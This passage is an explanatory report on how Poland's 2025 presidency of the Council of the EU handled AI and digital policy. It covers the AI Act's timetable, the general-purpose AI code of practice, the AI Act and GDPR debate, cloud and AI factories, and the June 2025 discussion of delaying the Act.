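# Poland's 2025 presidency of the Council of the EU and its handling of AI and digital policy

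## What could Poland decide as Council president, and what did it set out to do?

Poland held the presidency of the Council of the European Union from 1 January to 30 June 2025. In the Council, ministers from the 27 member states amend and adopt EU laws, usually together with the European Parliament. The member state holding the presidency chairs most of the Council's meetings for six months. During Poland's term, the first parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, began to apply. The Act had been in force since 1 August 2024, but most of its requirements did not yet apply, and in June 2025 the Council began discussing whether to postpone some of them.

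A Polish minister speaking during the presidency could be giving Poland's own view, summing up the views of 27 governments as chair, or announcing something the Council had agreed. These statements carry very different weight because of how the EU makes its laws.

### How an EU law passes

With few exceptions, only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. It sends the proposal to the Council and Parliament, and the law passes if both approve the same text. As the Council of the EU explains in *The ordinary legislative procedure*, a working party of national experts first examines a proposal's technical side. Harder political questions go up to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, and ministers take the final decision. Parliament works out its position separately, in its committees.

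The Council often adopts a "general approach", a political position on the text, before Parliament has voted. This gives Parliament an idea of where the governments are heading but does not replace the Council's formal position. Negotiators from the Council, Parliament and Commission can then meet informally in "trilogues" to seek a deal, which each institution must afterwards approve. If the first reading fails to produce an agreement, a second follows, with a limit of three months for each institution (four with an extension). After that, a conciliation committee can try again. Over 85% of the laws that pass do so at the end of the first reading or the start of the second. The first reading has no time limit, though, and some proposals remain under negotiation through many presidencies. Poland inherited a revision of air passengers' rights that had been stuck in the Council since 2013.

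The Council can ask the Commission for a proposal. The Commission may refuse, provided it explains why.

Amending an existing law takes the same procedure. The AI Act's dates are part of its text, so changing them required a Commission proposal and the consent of both Parliament and the Council. The 2026 postponement was made this way, and Parliament voted on the amending regulation on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026).

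### What the presidency controls

The presidency's powers are procedural. According to the Council of the EU, the presidency plans and chairs meetings of ministers (except foreign ministers) and of most of the preparatory bodies below them. It sets the agendas, so it decides which proposals get time and which wait. Before a debate, it can circulate a discussion paper with questions for ministers, and the choice of questions strongly influences what they discuss. When governments disagree over a text, the presidency drafts the compromise. It also leads the Council's side in trilogues.

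The chair is supposed to be neutral, even towards its own country's preferences. Frank Häge, a political scientist at the University of Limerick, writes in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (2019) that the presidency formally "just chairs", but that member states have over time given it procedural powers that a government could use for its own ends. The Lisbon Treaty of 2009 reduced the presidency's role in what Vaznonytė (2022), in *The Rotating Presidency of the Council of the EU after Lisbon*, calls "high politics", but the rotating chair kept real influence over the agenda and in trilogues. According to *What is the Presidency of the Council of the EU*, from the Institute of International and European Affairs in Dublin, the presidency cannot determine the EU's political agenda alone but can affect its pace.

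A presidency can use most of these tools only when there is a proposal to negotiate. In the first half of 2025 the Commission had not proposed any amendment to the AI Act, so Poland had no compromise text to draft and no trilogue to lead on that law. It could still set the agenda and write discussion papers.

The presidency also gave Poland no power to enforce the Act. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include large language models. National authorities supervise AI systems on their own markets. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, sets out this division of labour in *Governance*, and the Council presidency has no role in it.

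### The AI Act's timetable in January 2025

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a short list of practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build databases, and emotion recognition at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that a system is high-risk if its intended use is on a list in the Act, which includes screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and marking students. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or the product itself, as with some medical software. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess whether it meets requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Most other AI systems face no new duties, though transparency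 rules apply to chatbots and deepfakes.

A separate chapter of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document how the models work, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", such as the potential to help someone build a biological weapon or to escape human control, must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a measure of total computation).

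The original start dates, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, stretched over two and a half years. The table combines them with the explanations in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the enforcement dates in its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

| Date | What was due to start |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; the duty of AI literacy, under which organisations must see that staff who work with AI understand it well enough |
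| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; deadline for member states to designate authorities and adopt rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those for high-risk systems in listed uses; the AI Office's power to enforce the rules on new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products; enforcement for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |

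Only the first of these dates fell within Poland's term. The bans that took effect then could be only weakly enforced for six months, because the Act's chapter on penalties did not apply until August 2025. Since then, a company that uses a banned application can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the Commission announcement that Portugal Global reprinted in *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force*.

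The last two rows are out of date for high-risk systems. For example, the rules for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

### Why companies were waiting for a code and for standards

The AI Act sets out what a provider must achieve but leaves much of the technical detail to other documents. Two sets of these documents were due around the time of the Polish presidency, and neither was ready when the presidency began.

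The missing document for general-purpose models was the code of practice, which covers transparency, copyright and risk management. Signing it is voluntary, but once the AI Office and the AI Board have judged the code adequate, a provider can rely on it to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, which set the core duties for these models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for that chapter. When the Act entered into force, the Commission expected to finish the code by April 2025 (*AI Act enters into force*, 2024). The legal deadline was 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began (*Article 56 codes of practice*). That date fell in Poland's term, but thirteen independent experts were writing the code, not the Council. The AI Office organised the work, and more than 1,000 interested parties contributed.

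High-risk systems needed harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from the European standards bodies. For example, the Act requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to use data of adequate quality and to make its system accurate and open to human oversight. A harmonised standard specifies which tests the company's engineers need to run and what they need to record. If the company follows a standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, the law presumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The company may use another method, but then has to show for itself that the system complies. The Commission calls the standards voluntary "but decisive for legal certainty", and authorities also need them to know what to check.

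In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards, with an initial deadline of 30 April 2025. In June 2025 Parliament's research service cited press reports that the work would run into 2026. *AI Act implementation timeline* (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025) also reports the view of the Commission's scientific service that the standards had to be published before August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to apply. So by the spring of 2025 companies could reasonably fear that they would have to comply before anyone had told them in detail how. This was a practical problem with the timetable, and even someone who supported every requirement in the Act could worry about it.

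Member states' only formal channel into these matters was the European Artificial Intelligence Board, or AI Board, which is separate from the Council and has one representative from each member state. A member state chairs the Board, and under the European Commission's *Article 65*, the AI Office attends its meetings, prepares the agendas and serves as its secretariat. The Board discusses guidelines and draft implementing rules, helps national authorities apply the Act consistently, and advises on AI policy more broadly. It took part in judging whether the code of practice was adequate, but it cannot amend the Act or fine a company. According to the European Commission, it met twice during Poland's term, on 24 March and 30 June 2025.

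### "Security, Europe!"

Poland gave its presidency the motto "Security, Europe!" and divided security into seven kinds: external, internal, information, economic, energy, food and health. Digital policy fell under several of them. The Polish Presidency of the Council of the EU (2025) treated regulation as an economic security problem in its programme, writing that "the dense network of EU regulations is an increasing burden" on a continent losing its competitive position.

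The digital part of the programme is about a page long and begins with cybersecurity. Poland promised to update the Cyber Blueprint, the EU's plan for handling large-scale cyberattacks, and to bring civilian and military cyber defence closer together. Of these, ministers completed the Blueprint update. Poland also wanted a debate on whether the many new digital laws worked efficiently. Its most specific idea for simplifying the rules was a single point for reporting incidents. A company that suffers a cyberattack may have to notify one authority under cybersecurity law and another under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and Poland wanted one report to cover both.

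This part of the programme is vague on AI. Poland planned to promote European AI research and competence centres and help markets adapt "to regulatory change", but did not name the AI Act there. In other chapters, it planned a discussion on AI in the workplace and Council conclusions on AI in science, and offered to continue work on a draft directive adapting civil liability rules to AI. Poland's joint plan with the next two presidencies, the Council of the EU's *The 18-month programme of the Polish, Danish and Cypriot Presidencies*, is even more general. It combines investment in AI with less regulatory burden, especially for small companies.

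The digital ministry's own brochure, *Polish Presidency of the EU Council*, does include the AI Act. It lists implementing the Act and helping to create a new EU strategy for AI as "key elements" of the second of four digital priorities, after cybersecurity and ahead of consistent digital regulation and external relations. The main programme probably differs because it follows the Council's workload, and by 2025 the Act was mostly work for the Commission and national authorities. The ministry's calendar gives a better idea of the balance between topics. Of the 20 events it lists in the main programme, nine are about cybersecurity and one, a workshop on AI safety standards in Warsaw, is about AI alone.

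The two politicians who mattered most for this agenda were Krzysztof Gawkowski, deputy prime minister and minister of digital affairs, and his deputy Dariusz Standerski, a secretary of state who handled these subjects in Brussels. On 28 January 2025 Standerski told Parliament's internal market committee about plans for an informal ministers' meeting on cybersecurity, the application of the AI Act, and new initiatives on AI factories and an "AI Apply Strategy", according to the European Parliament's *Polish Presidency debriefs EP committees on priorities* (2025). AI factories give startups and researchers access to supercomputers for developing AI. The strategy, which the Commission later named Apply AI, was meant to get more organisations to use AI.

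The next day Standerski spoke more bluntly about regulation to the industry committee. He called for "massive support" for AI and argued that Europe's recovery depended on deregulation and a common strategy, according to Stieffatre's report for the news service Agence Europe, *Polish Presidency of EU Council believes European technological leap forward is possible*. "It's not too late to jump on the bandwagon", Standerski said, "but we need to act very quickly".

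### Few laws to negotiate

Observers often judge a presidency by the laws it gets through the Council, and Poland had few proposals to work on. Europeans had elected a new Parliament in June 2024, and the new Commission took office only on 1 December, a month before Poland's term, so it had had little time to write proposals. Most of the large digital laws of the previous five years had already passed, and companies now had to comply with them. For its Digital Summit in Gdańsk in June 2025, the Polish ministry listed seven of these laws, including the AI Act, that small firms needed help with. Some older proposals were still open, such as the one against child sexual abuse online, on which governments had not yet agreed a position.

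In *Poland at the helm*, a study for the think tank network EPIN (European Policy Institutes Network), Zając (2025) argues that the shortage may have suited the Polish government. According to Zając, the government wanted a "frugal" attitude to new EU legislation and did not want voters to see it as the source of more rules from Brussels. Poland also had a presidential election in May 2025, which could have made the Council presidency, usually a technical job, an issue in domestic politics.

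Zając writes about EU legislation in general, so the argument needs some care when applied to digital law. There would have been few digital files under any presidency, so their number is poor evidence of Polish restraint. Restraint is easier to see in Poland's choice to put forward a debate about the burden of existing digital laws and a plan to merge reporting duties. But simplifying the law also required a legislative proposal, which only the Commission could make. Poland could raise the subject with ministers and press the Commission to act.

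## What did the presidency do on AI while the AI Act's first rules took effect?

The AI Act's bans and its AI literacy duty took effect on 2 February 2025, a month into Poland's term. The Act now banned social scoring, most emotion recognition at work, and police use of AI to predict from a personal profile alone that someone would commit a crime. The literacy duty applied to many more organisations than the bans did. An accountancy firm that gave its staff a chatbot, for example, had to make sure they understood its weaknesses.

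On 4 February, the Commission published guidelines on the Act's bans, followed two days later by guidelines on the definition of an AI system. They help companies judge whether a product falls under a ban, but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

The Act's bans were binding, but nobody could yet fine a company under the Act for using a banned system, because the rules on penalties and the deadline for naming national authorities came only in August. Poland's digital ministry, the Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji (2025), told the Polish parliament that the bans applied directly and required no change to Polish law, so a person harmed by a banned system could in principle go to court.

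Most governments then missed the August deadline. In early 2026 only nine of the 27 had officially designated their authorities, according to the think tank interface's *Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026). Poland was late too. By 2 August 2025 the government's Committee for European Affairs had passed the Polish bill (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, 2025), but it had not reached parliament and the country had no supervisory authority. Most of the resulting act took effect on 11 August 2026, as Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce* (2026) reports. By the end of September the new authority, KRiBSI, had a chair and was receiving its first complaints, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026).

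### The code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose AI models was also unfinished when Poland took over. The independent experts writing it chaired four working groups, which started in October 2024. The groups covered transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risk, reducing that risk by technical means, and reducing it through how a company is run (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025).

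The experts finished the first two drafts of the code of practice on 14 November and 19 December 2024, before Poland's term began, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The third was due in the week of 17 February 2025 but came out on 11 March, as Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports. The third draft contained two commitments for all providers, on transparency and copyright, and 16 on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk. LexisNexis' *Commission experts publish third draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives 30 March as the deadline for comments.

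The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The experts met separately with governments' representatives on the AI Board, where holding the Council presidency gave Poland no extra say.

The legal deadline of 2 May passed without a final text. The law firm blog Inside Global Tech (2025) links the delay to concerns that various interested parties had raised about the drafts. One critic was ZPP, a Polish employers' organisation. In *Putting simplification into action*, it objected to compulsory outside involvement in risk assessments, complicated reporting duties and copyright measures that it thought went beyond the Act. It wanted a much simpler final version.

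There are no known published comments by the Polish government on the content of the drafts. Standerski, the deputy digital minister, did discuss the code's lateness in an interview for *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready* (Bertuzzi, 2025), using it as an argument for possibly pausing the rules on general-purpose models. According to the same article, governments did have some leverage once the experts had finished. Member states and the Commission then had to assess whether the code was adequate, and a request for changes from any government could have delayed it beyond 2 August.

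The final code came out on 10 July, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). By then Denmark held the presidency. The code was almost ten weeks late, and providers had 23 days to study it before their duties began.

### The AI Act and the GDPR

Poland had more room to act on the overlap between the AI Act and the GDPR, because a debate among governments needs no proposal from the Commission. On 14 March 2025 it brought together two working parties, one on data protection and the other on telecommunications and the information society. It had circulated its questions on 26 February in the Council of the EU's *Joint discussion on the application of the GDPR and the AI Act* (2025). In short, they were:

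1. What difficulties will the authorities for the two laws have in applying both?
2. What difficulties will companies have in complying with both, and how can governments reduce the burden where duties are similar?
3. How will each country get its AI and data protection authorities to work together, and what already works?
4. What would make this cooperation easier, and what should the EU do?
5. How can regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under supervision, involve both kinds of authority?

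None of the five questions was about whether governments should amend either of the two laws or postpone a date, and in the paper Poland described the overlapping duties as "complementary". Most of the answers were therefore bound to be about guidance and coordination, so the debate is poor evidence of whether governments in March already wanted to change the AI Act.

Poland reported the answers on 25 April in the Council of the EU's *Main takeaways from the debate on the AI Act and the GDPR* (2025). Most member states said the two laws work differently. The GDPR protects the people whose data an organisation uses, and covers any processing of personal data within its scope, with or without AI. The AI Act is closer to product safety law, and covers AI systems whether or not they use personal data. Some governments concluded that a system could comply with one law but breach the other.

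Suppose a software company wants to sell a program that ranks job applicants, and trains it on 200,000 old applications from a recruitment agency. Its engineers check that the data represent different groups of applicants, test the rankings for errors and let recruiters overrule them. The program could then meet the AI Act's requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. But the applicants had sent their details to get a job. Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, an organisation can reuse personal data for a new purpose only under certain conditions, for example if the new purpose is compatible with the original one. If the training met none of those conditions, it was unlawful, however well the program works.

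To solve this problem, the company would need a lawful basis for using the applications, or other data, rather than more testing. Conversely, a competitor might train its program entirely on lawfully obtained data but sell it without the technical documentation that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. In March 2025 that second breach was still hypothetical because the high-risk rules did not yet apply, while the GDPR had applied for years.

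Some governments had a different worry, that a company could break both laws with a single action and face penalties under each. They wanted authorities to interpret the two laws consistently and stay in regular contact.

#### Two assessments of the same system

The second question produced a more practical complaint about overlapping assessments. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, public bodies and some companies must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. A city that used AI to help decide who gets housing benefit would probably need both, and would have to describe the same system and many of the same safeguards twice.

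The AI Act says its assessment should complement the GDPR one, but some member states still expected duplicated work and suggested standard templates, worked examples and a single model assessment for both laws. Another concern was how the assessments would handle conflicts between fundamental rights. For instance, a company may need to collect data on ethnicity, which it would otherwise avoid, to check whether a system discriminates by ethnicity. One suggestion was to examine whether companies would routinely put data protection first because they know it better than the other rights.

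#### Who should enforce, and where companies could test

Some governments wanted data protection authorities to enforce the AI Act as well. The Commission replied that each country was free to choose. Poland later chose a single new authority, KRiBSI. By contrast, interface found that 17 of the 19 countries that had designated or proposed their authorities by early 2026 had divided the work among several regulators. Poland's digital ministry defended the choice by pointing to the shortage of AI specialists, which had also come up in the March debate. It argued that if every regulator needed its own specialists, they would compete for the same few people.

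The AI Act required each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2026. In March 2025 a few had launched one, and most were still planning or developing theirs. Governments wanted data protection authorities involved from the start, so that a company would not spend months testing a product before learning that its use of data was unlawful. The authorities could also help the company carry out both impact assessments together. Many member states favoured compulsory transparency, with companies documenting their tests and changes to their algorithms, and the public getting a summary of each project without commercial secrets. Some governments pointed out that sandboxes are expensive to set up.

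#### What the governments asked of the Commission

The clearest request was for Commission guidelines on how the two laws fit together. Many governments said the AI Act was hard to interpret, especially in combination with other laws, and wanted guidance that would let companies reuse documents from one assessment in another. The Commission answered that it was already preparing the guidelines the Act requires on how it relates to other EU laws, as well as a questionnaire for the fundamental rights assessment. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, was also working on guidelines. The debate gave the Commission a list of subjects to cover in work it had already begun.

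As chair, Poland attributed views to "some", "many" or "most" member states without naming them, so readers can't tell how many governments "some" meant or which views came from Polish officials. Standerski did give Poland's own position on sandboxes in the June interview with Bertuzzi. Poland wanted regulators from several countries to run sandboxes together so that they would interpret the rules the same way. Standerski called 27 different ways of applying the AI Act the "worst-case scenario".

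### AI factories and cloud computing

Poland also used working-party debates to discuss the computers that AI companies need, including one on AI factories on 14 January 2025. The EU had selected the first supercomputing sites for these factories in December 2024, and the Commission was preparing a policy paper on the subject. According to the Council of the EU's *Main takeaways from the debate on AI Factories* (2025), most member states that spoke considered data, skilled people and supercomputers suited to AI essential.

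Many of the practical difficulties were about access. Researchers have long used Europe's supercomputers, but startups have different needs and may never have applied for computing time. Governments wanted companies to be able to use sites in other countries, even if their own country had not helped to fund them. This was especially important because sites might specialise, for example in healthcare or energy, and the right one for a company could be abroad. State aid rules were another problem, since a startup might face different paperwork at each site.

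Poland ended its summary with seven recommendations to the Commission:

- open access across the EU, with common standards and clear procedures
- easier access to data, and dedicated data spaces
- tax and visa incentives to attract AI specialists
- enough investment, from both EU and national budgets
- partnerships between AI factories in different countries
- regular contact with industry
- affordable computing time for startups, along with mentoring and technical and legal help

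Governments would be unlikely to object to any of these, partly because they leave out the difficult choices. Poland did not say how much money was enough or who should wait when a supercomputer was full. The summary lists several options for startups side by side, including access based on the quality of a proposal, subsidised access and a reserved share of computing power.

#### The February paper

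Supercomputers are mainly useful for training AI models, while trained models mostly run in ordinary data centres through cloud services. Poland addressed these data centres and services on 25 February in the Council of the EU's *Boosting Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2025). The EU had about 1,240 data centres with a capacity of 8.3 gigawatts (GW), compared with 25 GW in the US. Poland expected European capacity to reach 13 GW by 2027 and future needs to be 10 GW higher. That forecast is probably too low because it comes from an estate agent's report of November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

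Data centre permits took more than 20 months on average and construction another 12 to 24, so a company that applied in early 2025 could expect to open its data centre in late 2027 at the earliest. Poland put the average construction cost at €8.4 million per megawatt, at which rate closing the gap with the US would cost about €140 billion. But it also cited cloud providers' estimate of at least €1 billion for 200 to 300 megawatts, which is roughly half as much per megawatt. The paper's web link for the higher figure carries a ChatGPT tracking tag, so the source was probably found with a chatbot. Poland estimated that training the very largest models would require a site of more than 1 GW, and the EU had none in operation.

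The paper also reports that European providers' share of Europe's cloud market, including the UK and Switzerland, fell from 27% in 2017 to 13% in 2022, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google held most of the rest. The market was growing quickly, so European companies could lose share and still sell more. The largest of them, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had 2% each.

Poland asked the other governments how to build sustainable data centres faster, spread them more evenly across the EU and make sure that the most critical services ran on "sovereign" cloud capacity, meaning capacity that Europe controls. Governments had already failed to agree on what a sovereign cloud was when they negotiated a cybersecurity certificate for cloud services, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025).

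#### What the Commission did next

The Commission presented its AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) later listed the plan's five main subjects as computing infrastructure, data, skills, the development and adoption of AI, and simpler regulation. The first three were the ones most governments had stressed in January. The Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, deals with all the problems raised in Poland's February paper.

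| Problem | Poland's paper, February 2025 | Commission's proposal, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity | 8.3 GW in the EU, 25 GW in the US | Triple EU capacity in five to seven years |
| Slow permits | Simpler rules, with one digital contact point for applications | An EU-wide framework that simplifies the building of data centres |
| Uneven location | A question on how to spread data centres | Support for projects that spread capacity more evenly |
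| Dependence on foreign providers | A question on sovereign cloud for critical uses | Several levels of sovereignty, with governments assessing which uses need which |

The close resemblance doesn't prove that Poland influenced the Commission. Both drew on earlier work, notably Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which had called for more computing capacity and sovereign cloud services. The Commission had opened the January debate with its own presentation, so governments were partly reacting to its ideas. The file name of Poland's February paper contains "CADA", the abbreviation for the Cloud and AI Development Act. The Commission was already planning that law, and Poland was collecting governments' views on it.

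The two documents also use different market figures. According to the Commission, EU providers' share of the cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered since. Poland gave 27% and 13% for the same years, a drop of the same size.

Denmark continued work on the subject after Poland and prepared a paper, the Council of the EU's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2025), for a working-party discussion on 30 September 2025. Ministers gave their first reactions to the finished proposal on 9 June 2026, and most were favourable, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States say Tech Sovereignty Package is moving in the right direction*. The German minister did not want another layer of bureaucracy. Standerski, now speaking only for Poland, asked for the same standards in every country, much as he had for the AI Act a year earlier.

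## Did Poland propose to delay the AI Act, and what came of it?

In June 2025, Poland presented ministers with a list of suggestions from outside groups that included delaying the AI Act, and Standerski then argued for a version of the delay himself. Poland could not formally propose one, because only the Commission can propose amendments.

### The push to cut red tape

The suggestion grew out of a wider effort to make EU law cheaper to follow. On 20 March 2025 the European Council, where the member states' leaders meet, called for cutting the cost of administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by at least 35% for small and medium-sized firms. Meeting these targets could save companies €37.5 billion.

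Postponing rules that had not yet started to apply was a quick way to relieve companies. On 26 February 2025 the Commission proposed its first omnibus, a package that amends several laws at once. It included a "stop-the-clock" directive to postpone some rules on sustainability reporting and on companies' duty to check their business partners for harm to people and the environment. Under Poland's presidency, the Council and Parliament passed the directive unchanged on 14 April, in under seven weeks, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus simplification legislative packages* (2025). A second directive, on the content of the same duties, took much longer. National officials met 13 times before the ambassadors agreed a negotiating position on 23 June.

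By June, Poland had seen that governments could agree on new dates far faster than on new rules. But the sustainability delay was meant to give lawmakers time to change the duties themselves, while the main argument for delaying the AI Act was that the standards weren't ready.

### Poland's note to ministers

Poland reported on its simplification work in the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), a note dated 2 June. The work consisted of the March debate on the AI Act and the GDPR, a questionnaire for governments on digital tools, and a roundtable on 10 April.

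The note lists 13 organisations that attended the roundtable along with Commission officials, all of them industry bodies. They included BusinessEurope, DigitalEurope, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, and associations of telecoms operators, commercial broadcasters, data centres and small digital firms. No trade union, consumer organisation or digital rights group is on the list. Poland also mentioned detailed written contributions from "numerous organisations", but did not name them.

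Postponement appears in one row of a long table of ideas. The suggestion was to reuse the stop-the-clock mechanism to postpone the start of technology laws "if compliance tools like standards are not available". The two examples were the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. The row does not specify the length of the delay or which parts of the AI Act it should cover.

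Poland presented the table as stakeholders' ideas, "offered for further analysis", but also took a position on them. It selected the ideas that groups of stakeholders had raised repeatedly, wrote that they "should be recommended", and ended by calling for faster simplification.

Most of the other ideas on the AI Act would have left its timetable alone:

- exemptions or simpler routes to compliance for small firms
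- waivers or faster assessments for simple high-risk systems that sell in small numbers
- vouchers to help small firms pay for assessments
- a questionnaire that tells a company its system's risk level
- sandbox tests before a system has to comply in full
- joint guidance on the AI Act and the GDPR, with templates for the overlapping assessments
- matching assessment cycles under the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive, which covers algorithms that assign tasks to gig workers

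The waivers could have changed the Act more than a delay would, since some high-risk systems might never have gone through a full assessment.

### What happened on 6 June

Journalists and lobbyists described the note as a Polish proposal. *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Poland had "proposed delaying" the Act, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) wrote of a "Polish-led initiative". On the morning of the meeting, Helzer and Torres (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce expected Poland to "formally propose" a delay.

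The note alone doesn't show that Poland proposed a delay, but Standerski's behaviour at the ministers' meeting on 6 June partly does. He chaired the session and publicly promoted the stop-the-clock mechanism, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. On the sidelines he told Politico that a delay could be reasonable while the details of the rules were unknown. But PYMNTS's *Possible Delay in Implementing EU AI Act Now Formally on the Table* (2025) quotes him as saying that postponing enforcement for 12 months and doing nothing in the meantime would be "in vain". Poland's government therefore supported a delay, with conditions, but did not come up with the idea, since there were already reports in May that the Commission was considering a pause.

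Accounts differ on whether ministers debated the delay. Pinsent Masons' *Ideas to simplify EU digital rulebook put to law makers* reports that Poland presented the ideas but ministers did not discuss them. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2025) seem to support this, since they list the note under "any other business" and record only that the Council "took note" of it.

Andrews reports in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that Jan Kavalírek, Czechia's deputy industry minister, wanted a two-year delay for every part of the AI Act not yet in force. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was "very open" to reviewing the deadlines because the standards were late, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2025). Spain's Óscar López supported simplification but not deregulation, saying, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks."

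These quotations are better evidence than the minutes, which record formal outcomes. The minutes leave out what ministers said even about satellites, on which they had a scheduled exchange of views. So ministers gave their opinions on a delay but did not vote on it or agree a common position.

The most important statement came from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, who told ministers that if standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". She also complained that talk of a delay was creating uncertainty and making companies less willing to engage with the process. On the same day, the Commission opened a consultation on the high-risk rules.

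### Standerski's conditions

In the 11 June interview with Bertuzzi, Standerski opposed an unconditional pause. He wanted a delay only if the tools for compliance were missing when the rules were due to start. By tools he meant the standards for high-risk systems and the code of practice for general-purpose models. His position went further than the Commission's internal discussions, which so far had covered only the high-risk rules.

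Including general-purpose models created a timing problem, because their providers' duties would start on 2 August but the Commission did not plan to propose amendments until the last quarter of the year. Standerski suggested an informal understanding that, in the meantime, the Commission would not take member states to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to implement the rules.

That would have protected governments more than companies. The duties apply directly to providers, so a promise not to sue Poland would not have released OpenAI or Mistral from them. In any case, the AI Office could not enforce the duties until August 2026.

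Standerski also described two objections he was hearing. Some people feared that if the start date depended on conditions, the rules would never start. Companies help to write the standards, so a company that disliked the rules would have a reason to work slowly. Others feared that everyone would be in the same position after a fixed delay of, say, six months. He had no answer yet and called for "long discussions". One obvious compromise was a conditional delay with a final deadline, which the Commission proposed five months later.

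Standerski cared less about the date than about how governments applied the Act. He wanted cross-border sandboxes and more money for the AI Office in the next EU budget. He did not want to return to 2020, "when we had no AI Act".

He expected the discussion to continue at Poland's digital summit in Gdańsk on 17 and 18 June, in a technical meeting of the Council on 24 June and at the AI Board on 30 June. Gdańsk also hosted the European AI Forum, a meeting of ministers, officials and industry under the presidency's patronage. Participants discussed the need for clearer standards and certification, especially for small firms, according to Futurium's *European AI Forum in Gdansk*.

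### The arguments over a delay

Businesses argued for a delay mainly because preparations were unfinished. As Helzer and Torres argued, guidance was still in draft, the AI Office was not fully operational and national authorities were "underdeveloped". Stieffatre's *'AI Act'* reports that CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, called on 26 June for a halt until preparations were complete. This argument is convincing for high-risk systems, because without standards a company has to pay for its own interpretation of the law and may have to redo the work when the standards come out.

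The US Chamber's argument about cost is weaker. The Chamber cited figures from the EU's impact assessment, which put the cost for a small firm to start complying at €300,000 to €400,000, plus €29,277 a year for each system. But a firm that can't afford this in 2026 probably can't afford it in 2027 either, unless the standards make compliance cheaper. If the costs are too high, that is a reason to change the requirements.

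AI regulators could also have given companies that were trying to comply more time, without a change in the law. Eduardo Ustaran, a privacy lawyer, told Andrews that data protection authorities had given companies time to adjust after two EU court rulings upset the rules on sending personal data abroad. But a company would then depend on the goodwill of its regulator, while a change in the law would protect it everywhere in the EU.

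Civil-society groups objected partly to the procedure. Citizens Network Watchdog Poland complained in *Attempts to delay the AI Act are a threat to democracy* (2025) that officials were preparing changes without real public consultation or published evidence. It signed a joint letter asking the Commission to enforce the Act and assess the impact of any amendment. The guest list of the April roundtable supports the complaint. Poland could fairly reply that its note had no legal effect, and that Parliament and the Council would have to examine any real proposal. But early discussions influence which proposals get written, and industry had much better access to those discussions.

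The critics' best argument was that the prospect of a delay leads governments to put off naming their authorities. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, called this a "vicious circle", as Stieffatre reports in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. The lack of authorities was one of the US Chamber's reasons for wanting a delay.

A delay also leaves the people the high-risk rules are meant to protect with less protection. A job applicant rejected by a biased program can still rely on the GDPR and equality law, but those laws, unlike the AI Act, do not require the program's developer to test it and document the results.

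Supporters could answer that authorities would struggle to check such tests without standards. That justifies waiting for the standards, but not the unconditional two-year pause that Czechia wanted.

### From "no pause" to a proposal

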